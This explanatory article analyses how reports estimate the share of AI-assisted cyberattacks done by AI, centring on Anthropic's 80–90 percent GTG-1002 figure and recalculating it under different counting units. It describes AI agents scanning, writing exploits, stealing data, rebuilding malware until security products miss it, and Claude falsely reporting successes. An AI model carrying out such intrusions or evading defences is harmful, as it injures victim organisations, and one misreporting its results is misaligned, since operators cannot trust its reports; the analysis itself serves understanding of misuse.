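# How Much of an AI-Assisted Cyberattack Did the AI Do? Estimating the Shares of Machine and Human Work

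## What does it mean to say that an AI did part of an attack?

When companies report a cyberattack in which the attackers used artificial intelligence, they often estimate how much of the work the AI did. The best known estimate is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which puts the AI's share at 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work", meaning the hands-on execution of the attack rather than choosing targets and approving stages. Not all estimates use this measure. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026) cites the security firm Check Point's account of a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies, in which Anthropic's Claude generated and ran about three-quarters of the commands. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes "nearly all of the work" to AI agents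 in a criminal's theft of login tokens from more than 40 corporate accounts, but gives no unit for that work.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a series of stages. Many use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the nonprofit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK sorts the methods by the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a network or keeping access to it.

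People, AI models and ordinary programs can all do some of this work. An operator is a person who directs an attack while it runs. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, and chooses its next action based on the results. Ordinary software follows rules that someone wrote in advance. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gives the example of an old-style web scanner, which crawls a site and flags whatever matches a known pattern. An agent can pick out promising parts of the site, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and interpret what happens. The distinction between agents and ordinary software is not always clear, because "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI stresses completing tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own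 process and use of tools.

The first step in an attack is choosing a target. In the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, people chose the targets and entered them into the system. Software can also choose targets, crudely, by scanning the internet for any machine with a known weakness.

Attackers then need servers, accounts and tools. A person usually rents the servers and buys or steals access to a model. Agents write much of the code. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 574 had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Other tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, are free to download. In a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic described in 2026, AI workflows also registered web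 domains and set up the machines that sent deceptive emails. The operators stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows.

During reconnaissance, the attacker finds out which machines and services the target exposes. A scanner probes the target, and a person or an agent reads the results and looks for a way in. In its catalogue entry for the 2025 campaign, MITRE credits Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with scanning, researching a specific flaw and writing the exploit. An operator still had to approve the exploit's use. This is an approval point, where the attack pauses until a person decides whether to continue.

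Once inside, attackers collect passwords and keys, use them to reach further machines (lateral movement), and gather data. An agent can test which passwords and keys work on which systems and sort the data by value. Only 54 of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used a model for lateral movement. The attackers in the 2025 campaign did give a model this work, but a person directed the final download of the stolen files.

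Somebody then has to use what the attack produced, by reading it for intelligence, selling it or demanding money. Anthropic saw signs that the 2025 operators passed their access on to other teams. An agent can also write the ransom demand. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack, investigated by the cloud security firm Sysdig, in which an AI encrypted a victim's configuration records and left a note asking for payment. The AI never stored the encryption key, so paying could not have brought the records back.

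ATT&CK has no separate stage for choosing a target, or for reading or selling data after it has left the network. Counting by ATT&CK stage therefore leaves out work at the start and end of an attack, where people have made many of the decisions.

### From one instruction to many commands

The commands an agent issues far outnumber the instructions its operator types. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains why, using OpenAI's coding agent as an example. A program takes the operator's instruction, adds background text and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model as a prompt. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. For a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Everything from the operator's instruction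 to that answer is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose an operator asks for a map of a network. The model's first response may be a request to run a scanner. The program runs the scanner and returns a list of machines, and the model's next response may be a request to examine one of them. Nobody typed or planned that second command.

In this arrangement the model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called scaffolding, carries out the commands. The scaffolding also gives the model tools, keeps records and passes work from one stage to the next. In the 2025 campaign it tracked where each attack stood, moved it between phases and combined results. The division of labour is especially clear in an agent that the security firm Symantec captured in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*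 (2026), a model was to plan and drive the attack while conventional modules did the scanning, break-ins and cryptocurrency mining.

A session is a series of turns with a shared history. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of ordinary Claude Code use. A typical session had about four turns, and an instruction led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred.

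### The share as a fraction

A step is whatever unit a report counts: a request, a command, a task or a phase. The share of steps is then

share of steps = steps done by AI ÷ all steps counted

If a person gives four instructions and an agent takes forty actions, the agent's share of the total is 40 ÷ 44, or 91 percent. An ordinary afternoon of programming with Claude Code has roughly this split. A figure in this range can therefore result from the way agents work, whether or not the task is an attack.

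To calculate the fraction, an analyst has to choose a unit to count, and the choice changes the result. If one of those forty actions starts a scanner that sends 10,000 probes, and the analyst counts each probe as a further step, the total rises from 44 to 10,044. Counting larger units, such as attack stages, has the same problem. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK stage Defense Evasion into two, which raised the number of stages for attacks on company networks from 14 to 15 (*Updates*, 2026). An AI that had a part in seven of the old stages, including Defense Evasion, had a share of 50 percent. If it had a part in both of the stages that replaced Defense Evasion, its share of the same attack is now 53 percent.

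An estimate of the AI's share also needs a list of what counts as the whole. Tactical work is narrower than a campaign, which also includes selecting targets and building the scaffolding. The two are easily confused. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes a blog post in which Anthropic itself applied its percentage to "the campaign".

Finally, an estimate needs a rule for crediting each step. Crediting the scanner's 10,000 probes to the agent that started it makes the AI's share almost 100 percent, while crediting them to ordinary software leaves the agent with only its own forty actions, or 0.4 percent. Anthropic wrote down such a rule for its study of coding sessions. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated planning (what to do) from execution (how to do it), and assigned each decision to the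 user or to Claude. By this measure, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Readers may disagree with the classifier's judgement in a given case, but they can examine the rule, which most published figures about attacks don't provide.

### Three claims in one percentage

Readers tend to infer three things from a single percentage. The first is activity, or how much of the attack the AI carried out. The second is direction, or how far the AI acted without a person telling it what to do. The third is dependence, or how much worse the attack would have gone without the model, all else being equal. A share of steps measures only activity.

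An accountant who cannot program might ask an agent for a script that checks the month-end books. She specifies the rules the script must enforce and catches a case that it handles wrongly. If her session resembles the average one, the agent carries out about 91 percent of the steps, but she makes most of the decisions about what to do. She may depend on the agent only slightly, because she could have made the same checks in a spreadsheet by evening. The agent could carry out the same share of the steps for a colleague with ten thousand ledgers to check, who could not do the job at all without it.

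The machine's share can be higher when the person is more skilled and contributes more knowledge. In Anthropic's coding data, an instruction from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about twelve. Counted as above, this gives the AI 83 percent of the steps in a novice's session and 92 percent in an expert's. Novices also succeeded less often, reaching a verified success in 15 percent of sessions, against 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or better.

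Attacks show the same separation. Clark called JADEPUFFER an operation that a language model drove from end to end. That description is well supported on activity, by more than 600 distinct pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose, and by a working repair 31 seconds after a failed login. It is weaker on direction, because Clark later clarified, as reported in Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*, that a person had set up the operation, pointed it at its target and provided the servers. The database password came from an earlier compromise. On dependence, Clark found none of the individual techniques new or sophisticated, so it is unclear how well a competent criminal would have done with conventional tools.

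Anthropic's term "uplift" refers to that last comparison. It means the additional harm, in speed, scale or depth, that attackers can do with AI. Measuring uplift requires an estimate of how the attack would have gone without AI, which counting steps can't provide.

### Who publishes the figures, and what they can see

Most of the figures come from AI companies, security firms and incident responders, the specialists victims call after a break-in. Each sees an attack from its own vantage point.

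An AI company has records of only the requests sent to its own models and the responses. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that it could see only the use of Claude. It can see less when customers build their own agents on its models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company has no reliable way to join these customers' separate requests into sessions, and that a person may review an agent's work where the company cannot observe it. Missing this human work raises the AI's estimated share. The company's records also omit work done by a rival's model. The attacker in the Mexican case used Claude and also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data, so neither company's records alone would have included all of the AI's work.

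Investigators on the victim's side can see which commands arrived and exactly when, but have to infer who or what composed them. Sysdig's researchers could not see the agent's instructions, so they relied on the style of the code and the speed of its corrections. Incident responders sometimes see the instructions too. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, in which an attacker used a chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. The attacker had run the agents inside the victim's cloud account, which is probably how the investigators could describe the instructions as well as the damage.

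The attacker's own files are the rarest source. They can show how the people and the machine divided the work, but sometimes they show only what someone intended. Symantec obtained the agent's instructions through a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers, and the decoy did not run the attacker's tools. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, but that limit does not show how many actions the agent completed.

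Some publishers combine these views. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases, Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. In September 2026 the group had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By November it had reported one, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026), after investigators found the software on a server its owner had left open.

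All of these publishers have something to gain from a striking number. A high share makes an AI company's model look capable and its security team look watchful, though it also shows that criminals or spies found its product useful. Anthropic said it published its September 2026 findings because it had a responsibility to disclose misuse; it was then preparing to sell stock to the public (WDBO, 2026). Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. Clark recommends runtime threat detection and ends the article with an invitation to try Sysdig's product. Mayoral-Vilches, who complains that vendors of security tools advertise "autonomous" systems whose findings people still check, has a competing tool that he calls semi-autonomous. Google sells both AI models and the services of people who investigate their misuse.

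## How did Anthropic arrive at "80 to 90 percent"?

Anthropic estimated the AI's share from its records of how the attackers used Claude, but it has not published the calculation. It cites the speed and number of requests, patterns in the activity, and the amount of data Claude read compared with the text it wrote. This evidence makes it likely that software did most of the hands-on work, but it isn't enough to derive a particular percentage. Anthropic has also used the same percentage to describe the AI's share of several different things.

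### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and calls the group behind it GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified the affected organisations. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the attribution to China "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

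The attackers built a system around Claude Code. When an operator entered a target, the system started agents on reconnaissance. Claude split the attack into smaller tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to other instances of itself. The system kept separate records for each target, so several attacks could run at once. Claude also documented each attack as it went, which let one operator take over from another or resume work after a break.

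Besides approving exploits and the final download, people decided whether the agents could use stolen credentials to reach further machines. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a person also had to review Claude's list of the systems it had found before Claude started testing them for weaknesses.

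Anthropic presented the GTG-1002 campaign as an escalation from the "vibe hacking" case it had reported that summer. In the earlier case, the attacker entered networks through compromised VPNs, the connections that let staff work remotely, and people directed the operation throughout. In the later campaign, people mainly reviewed results and gave approval.

The November report gives no percentage for the earlier case, so readers can't tell how much the AI's share had grown. It may not have grown much, since Claude takes about 90 percent of the steps even in an ordinary coding session where a person directs every turn. The clear difference between the two cases is how often people told the AI what to do next.

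### From request rates to a percentage

Anthropic explains its method in one sentence, saying that an analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" confirmed that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. Its report adds that activity peaked at thousands of requests, at several per second, and that Claude took in far more data than it wrote. The report doesn't say what unit the percentage is based on, give any totals or explain the range, which could reflect uncertainty about the whole campaign or differences between targets.

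The speed is good evidence of automation, because nobody can type several requests a second. But the combined rate depends heavily on how many agents are running. If 30 agents each send one request every ten seconds, Anthropic receives three requests a second, even though each agent is working slowly enough for a person to follow.

A peak can also be short. At two requests a second, 5,000 requests take about 42 minutes. Anthropic gave no average rate for the campaign, which ran for up to two weeks before the company detected it.

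Anthropic initially misstated the rate of requests in the shorter summary it published alongside the report. On 14 November 2025, a day after publication, it changed "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", according to a note at the end of the summary. The first rate is at least hundreds of times higher than the second, yet the estimate of 80 to 90 percent stayed the same. The error may have affected only the summary's wording, but readers can't check, because Anthropic never showed how it got from a rate of requests to a share of the work.

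The speed of the requests also doesn't show whether the model chose them. Suppose the scaffolding has a rule to query the model about every machine that a scanner finds. If the scanner finds 500 machines, the scaffolding sends 500 requests in quick succession, and the model has chosen none of them. Requests can come just as quickly when the model reads the scan results and selects which machines to examine.

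The GTG-1002 system seems to have worked in both ways. According to the report, Claude divided the attacks into tasks, while the scaffolding adapted later requests to what earlier ones had found. Anthropic could probably have separated the model's choices from the scaffolding's to some extent, since Claude Code is its own product and the company has written that it can link Claude Code requests across sessions and follow an agent's work from start to finish. But it published only one figure, which does not separate them.

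Counting requests has a different weakness because Anthropic's records cover only the use of Claude. An operator who spends an hour trying out a stolen password by hand adds nothing to the count. The records can show how many requests followed a person's instruction and how many were made automatically, but not how much work people did elsewhere.

Anthropic did not say which "activity patterns" it had analysed. It did disclose one pattern, the group's working hours, as evidence that the group was Chinese, and those hours also suggest that people were closely involved. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the group also took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. His testimony appears in the House Committee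 on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Since agents don't need breaks, the schedule suggests that operators were usually at their desks while the agents ran, perhaps because the attack so often needed their approval, but it doesn't show how much they did there.

The imbalance between reading and writing is the weakest evidence for the AI's independence. Anthropic took it to mean that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to review. But agents usually read much more than they write, because the scaffolding resends earlier results with every prompt. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls, each call returns 1,000 words, and the model writes 50 words to request each one. The model then reads 820,000 words in total and writes 2,000, a ratio of 410 to 1. An agent tidying up a company's own files with the same pattern of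 calls would produce the same ratio.

A person may also have read the little that the model wrote. If an operator asks what a large database contains, a good answer is a short summary. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote summary reports that the operators reviewed before they approved the final theft of data. The imbalance is therefore evidence that Claude processed a lot of material, but it does not show that people took no part in the analysis.

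Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case. The company did not say whether Claude helped sort the work into human and machine parts. If it did, the result would depend on its instructions, as with the AI classifier in Anthropic's study of coding sessions.

### A share of what?

Anthropic has described the whole in several ways, both in its publications and in Graham's testimony.

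| Where the figure appears | Whose share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's full report, executive summary | AI, 80–90% | "tactical operations" |
| Full report, main text | AI, 80–90% | "all tactical work" |
| Full report, main text | People, 10–20% | "total effort" |
| Anthropic's shorter summary | AI, 80–90% | "the campaign" |
| Graham's written testimony, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's record | AI, 80–90% | the campaign's tasks |
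| Graham's spoken testimony, same record | AI, 80–90% | work that people previously had to do |

"Tactical operations" and "all tactical work" mean much the same thing. "Total effort" is broader, because it should also include building the attack system, which Klein called the hardest part of the operation. The AI's 80 to 90 percent and the people's 10 to 20 percent can be added to make 100 percent only if both are shares of the same total. Suppose the tactical work took 100 units of effort, 85 from the AI and 15 from people. If people spent another 20 units building the system, they did 35 of the 120 units, or 29 percent of the total effort, even though the AI did 85 percent of the tactical work.

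The shorter summary also says that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", apparently meaning an attack on one target. This allows a rough check on what Anthropic counted as a step. If those decisions were the only human steps and made up 10 to 20 percent of the total, each attack had between 20 and 60 steps. The steps can't be individual requests if an attack involved thousands of them, because five decisions and 5,000 requests would put the human share at 0.1 percent. Either Anthropic was counting much larger units, or it included human work beyond the critical decisions.

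Graham's written testimony suggests larger units. He told the committee that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and that in the remaining tasks people reviewed Claude's outputs and directed the models. This is the closest Anthropic has come to naming a unit. But he didn't say what counted as a task or how many there were, and Anthropic could not have worked out how many tasks people performed from request rates alone.

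In his spoken statement, Graham instead called the figure a share of the work "that previously required humans to do". This compares the campaign with an attack without AI. Attackers already had scanners and password crackers, so a scan that a person could start with one command would account for very little of the human work. The same scan could account for most of the steps if an analyst counted every probe the scanner sent.

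Graham also gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Klein had told CyberScoop that the work would have taken about ten people. By headcount, the AI's share is again about 90 percent, whether the operator is one of the ten or an eleventh person. Anthropic has not said how it arrived at ten people, or whether it derived that number from the "80 to 90 percent" estimate or the other way around.

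### Objections, and Anthropic's answers

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack. But she wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that outsiders still did not know how often people had to intervene, how reliable the outputs were, or which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools. The first gap matters most for the percentage, since nobody can check the AI's share without knowing what people did.

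Other critics objected to the lack of technical evidence. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as web addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can look for on their networks. A security specialist who writes as djnn argued that little of the report could be verified, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with, but did not want to make them public.

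That answers part of the complaint, because indicators can help another company confirm that an attack took place and find further victims. But they would not show how the attackers divided the work between people and AI, so even the organisations that received them may be unable to check the percentage.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta also had a commercial interest in the story because it develops rival models, but we can't judge whether the estimate is right from either company's interests.

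Others doubted that the models could do so much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why models would give these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" when other users got flattery, obstruction and nonsense. His question treats the figure as a success rate, but it is an estimate of the AI's share of the work. An agent can carry out 90 percent of the steps in an attack that fails, and most of the attacks in this campaign did fail. Claude also falsely reported some successes, which could have added to its activity without helping the attackers.

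The academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* had more specific doubts. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found 90 percent hard to believe because linking the phases of a complex attack without human checks remains difficult. She thought existing tools and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial and was more concerned that the AI had largely coordinated them itself.

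Mitrokotsa's description is close to Anthropic's. She called the event a hybrid in which AI carried out the technical work while people supervised the critical decisions. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was the most autonomous misuse his team had seen, but was not "fully automatic or fully agentic". They disagree mainly about whether this division of work justifies a figure as high as 90 percent.

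Doubts about what the models could do have since become harder to sustain. Claude later ran most of the commands in the Mexican break-in, and Anthropic's September 2026 report describes groups of agents that conducted reconnaissance, break-ins and theft against several victims for hours or days with little human input. These later attacks make a high share in this one more believable, though they can't confirm it. The objection to the undisclosed method has not weakened in the same way, because Klein and Graham added useful detail about what people did but neither explained how anyone had counted it.

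### How the figure grew in retelling

Some accounts kept Anthropic's original limits on the figure. A day after publication, the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) correctly described it as a share of "tactical operations". Nearly two weeks later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) referred to the "tactical workload" in a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to testify.

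Many others applied the figure to something broader. Fox Business reported that the model had carried out 80 to 90 percent of "the work". Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), published three days after Anthropic's report, said the AI had automated that share of the espionage campaign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applied the figure to "the effort involved in an intrusion". In July 2026, The Straits Times applied it to "the operation", and elsewhere in the same article gave only the upper end, "up to 90 per cent of an attack campaign".

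These changes affect what the figure means. "Effort" suggests labour or difficulty, and hundreds of routine requests may take less effort than one hard decision. Anthropic's full report uses "effort" only for the people's part. "Operation", like "campaign", can cover more than tactical work.

The broad version, however, appears in Anthropic's own shorter summary. A reporter could repeat that summary accurately and still give readers a larger claim than the one in the full report.

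Some retellings also changed the description of human involvement. Anthropic's full report says that the AI worked "independently", with people in supervisory roles. US Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote in a letter to the national cyber director that Claude had executed 80 to 90 percent of the operation "without any human involvement". But a person who approves an exploit is involved in the break-in that follows, even if an agent issues every command. The Ars Technica headline used the phrase "90% autonomous", which changed a claim about how much of the work the AI did into one about how much it did without human direction.

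In the cyber section of its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes the AI's share of an attack in phrases, such as "nearly all of the work" for the theft of login tokens, and never as a percentage. It also places the cases on a spectrum. At one end, attackers used Claude as a conversational assistant for writing malware. Further along, Claude ran commands in victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. At the far end, groups of agents worked for long periods with minimal supervision.

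The spectrum is vaguer than a percentage, but it describes who directed the work, which a share of steps leaves out. Anthropic adds that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from the attacks. It also says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

Anthropic has also changed how it uses the term "vibe hacking". In November 2025, it cited its earlier "vibe hacking" case as its example of people directing an attack. In September 2026, it used the term for operators who give the AI a general goal and let it examine the network, write and run scripts, and keep going until the task is done.

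## How much does the figure change with what is counted?

The AI's share of the same piece of work can range from zero to 99 percent, depending on the unit counted. Two worked examples in Anthropic's November 2025 report can be used to check this, because they list Claude's actions beside the operator's and give a time for each side. In one example, Claude looks for a weakness, writes an exploit and uses it to get in. In the other, Claude enters a database with stolen credentials, copies the contents and sorts them. Anthropic didn't calculate a share for either example, so the percentages below are this reference's own.

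### The two examples, recalculated

In the exploitation example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The AI's share of the time is lowest, at 86 percent, if Claude took one hour and the operator ten minutes (60 ÷ 70), and highest, at 99 percent, if Claude took four hours and the operator two minutes (240 ÷ 242). In the database example, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes, which gives the same range after rounding.

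Anthropic also listed what Claude and the operator each did. Claude has 14 actions in the exploitation example, grouped into five numbered tasks, and nine in the database example, each with its own number. In both examples, the operator's two actions are reviewing Claude's findings and giving approval.

| Unit counted | Exploitation: AI and human work | AI's share | Database: AI and human work | AI's share |
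|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1–4 hours and 2–10 minutes | 86–99% | 2–6 hours and 5–20 minutes | 86–99% |
| Listed actions | 14 and 2 | 88% | 9 and 2 | 82% |
| Claude's numbered tasks against the operator's actions | 5 and 2 | 71% | 9 and 2 | 82% |
| Approvals | 0 and 1 | 0% | 0 and 1 | 0% |

Counting listed actions puts the AI's share in both examples within Anthropic's range of 80 to 90 percent. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic counted that way, because small changes to the lists change the result. For example, the operator's review and approval could easily be listed as one action, which would raise the AI's share from 88 to 93 percent in the exploitation example and from 82 to 90 percent in the database example.

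The time ranges are probably too wide. Their lower ends pair Claude's shortest times with the operator's longest, although a longer job usually leaves a person with more to review. Pairing short times with short and long with long puts Claude's share at 95 to 97 percent. That is above Anthropic's published range, so the company probably either used a unit other than time or counted human work that the examples leave out.

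Anthropic doesn't explain how it timed the operators. Its records would show when an operator replied to Claude, but not how long the operator spent reading before replying. The timings also seem to leave out time spent waiting. If that time were counted, and an operator watched Claude throughout a four-hour run and then spent ten minutes on the review, the AI's share of the hours would be 240 ÷ 490, or 49 percent.

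### Splitting the work into smaller steps

In the exploitation example, the AI's share rises from 71 to 88 percent only because 14 small actions replace five larger tasks. The operator's side stays at two. If each of the 14 actions took 20 tool calls, and an analyst counted the calls, the share would be 280 ÷ 282, or 99 percent. In general, if the AI takes *n* steps and people take *h*, splitting each of the AI's steps into *k* parts changes its share from

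n ÷ (n + h) to kn ÷ (kn + h)

which gets closer to 100 percent as *k* grows.

An analyst could split the human work in the same way. Suppose the operator reviewed 20 findings one at a time. If each finding counts as a step and the approval as one more, the operator has 21 steps to Claude's 14, and the AI's share drops to 40 percent. Published figures are unlikely to understate the AI's share in this way, because software records every command an agent runs but not what an operator reads.

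Grouping steps into larger units can raise or lower the AI's share. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a company network, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Suppose a person did two steps, each in a different milestone, and an AI did the other 30. The AI's share of the steps would be 94 percent. Its share of the milestones would be 78 percent (seven of nine) if it gets credit only for those it completed alone, but could be 100 percent if it gets credit for every milestone it contributed to.

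### Retries and parallel agents

If failed attempts count as actions, a less reliable agent can have a higher share. Suppose one agent completes a job in 18 actions and the operator gives two approvals, so the AI's share is 90 percent. Another agent needs five attempts at every action, so it takes 90 actions to do the same job. With the same two approvals, its share is about 98 percent.

The victim's defences can have the same effect. In the Russian espionage operation that Anthropic described in September 2026, agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. When one had, the agents rebuilt the malware, and they were designed to repeat this until it went undetected. Each detection added AI steps without adding human ones, so better security software could have raised the AI's share.

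When work is measured in time, the AI's share also depends on how we count agents running at once. Suppose ten agents work side by side for an hour while an operator spends six minutes on them. Adding up the agents' time in minutes gives an AI share of 600 ÷ 606, or 99 percent. Counting the hour only once gives 60 ÷ 66, or 91 percent.

Repeating an attack on many targets can also raise the AI's share. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to break into one company and the operator takes two, so the AI's share is 83 percent. If the agent then repeats the method on 29 more companies without further approval, its share rises to 300 of 302 steps, or 99 percent. If the operator has to take the same two steps for every company, the share stays at 83 percent. Anthropic reported a case in which a criminal found one method that worked and used it, with slight changes, against about 30 AI companies in roughly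 four days.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research nonprofit METR tracks the abilities of AI agents, treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. An analyst could likewise publish the AI's share for a single target and state the number of targets separately. Readers could then tell whether the AI had taken over more of the work or had repeated the same work more often.

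### Machine hours and equal weights

An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. An agent may spend much of that hour waiting for a scanner to finish. But according to METR, agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

If the share is measured by time, a better model can have a lower share. If Claude takes four hours and the operator ten minutes, the AI's share is 96 percent. If a newer model does the same job in ten minutes, the AI's share falls to 50 percent, although the operator does no more than before. Counting actions has the same drawback if the newer model needs fewer of them.

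Counting steps equally also ignores how much each one matters. Suppose an agent runs nine port scans, which check what services a machine offers, and a person chooses the victim. The AI did 90 percent of the steps, but an analyst who thinks the choice of victim matters as much as all nine scans together could also correctly put its share of the attack at 50 percent.

The problem also arises outside cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives the example of a software developer who uses Claude for ten code changes in a day. Nine are minor documentation edits and one is a critical infrastructure change, so the number of changes is a poor measure of Claude's contribution.

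Routine steps can far outnumber the other steps in an attack. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes agents that a Chinese-speaking group used to search for flaws in network equipment. Most of the agents' actions were calls to a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into something like readable code. They made thousands of these calls, and one workflow produced just over a dozen possible flaws in a month. If every action counted equally, the AI's share would mostly reflect how often it had used the decompiler.

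Counting only approvals goes to the other extreme and gives the AI a share of zero in both of Anthropic's worked examples, even though the AI did hours of work. It also treats an operator who approves 50 requests without reading them the same as one who studies all 50 and rejects half.

### How long would a person have taken?

A better unit for the amount of work is human-equivalent time, meaning the time a skilled person would have needed to do the same work without AI. METR uses it to measure the difficulty of tasks. Applied to an attack, the AI's share would be

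human-equivalent time of the AI's work ÷ (human-equivalent time of the AI's work + time people actually spent)

When work is measured by how long it would take a person, splitting a task into smaller calls doesn't change the AI's share, and using a faster model doesn't lower it.

Retries no longer affect the figure if the analyst counts only successful work, as METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) does. METR had a language model read 5,305 records of Claude Code use by seven of its staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. It told the model to exclude failed and abandoned work, along with work that existed only because the staff were using agents, such as setting up the agents or fixing trivial bugs they had introduced. To estimate how long the staff had spent, METR added up the ten-minute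 periods in which they had typed at least one message, counting each period once even if someone was using several agents.

The exclusions would also change the figure for an attack. In both of Anthropic's examples, Claude writes a report on its findings, apparently for the operator to review. Without those reports, the AI's share of the listed actions would fall from 88 to 87 percent in the exploitation example and from 82 to 80 percent in the database example.

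To use human-equivalent time, the analyst has to estimate how long a person would have taken to do the AI's work, which depends partly on who that person is. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average and are new to each task. Their times may be fair estimates for an attacker in an unfamiliar network, but would be too long for one who had spent months there. Times from hacking contests can be too short. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, relied mainly on the time of the fastest team to solve each challenge, and later agreed that this could be much shorter than a typical expert's time.

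The imagined person also needs tools. A scan takes a minute or two of that person's time with a ready-made scanner, but could take days without one.

The figure also depends on whether a person would have done the work without AI. One METR employee judged that the equivalent of three and a half of eight pieces of work done with Claude Code would not have happened without AI. That work made up about 47 percent of the estimated human time. Attackers may also give agents work they would otherwise skip. The Russian group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, whereas people without AI might have searched for a few names and ignored the rest. In that case, crediting the AI with the time a person would need to read everything would exaggerate how much labour it had replaced.

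Even with these questions settled, the estimates are rough. METR compared its model's estimates with 34 made by staff, and the model's were typically within a factor of two to three, and usually too high. Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks whose actual times were known. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers had, but it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. If it made the same errors with attacks, an attack made up of many short tasks would appear to involve more work than it did.

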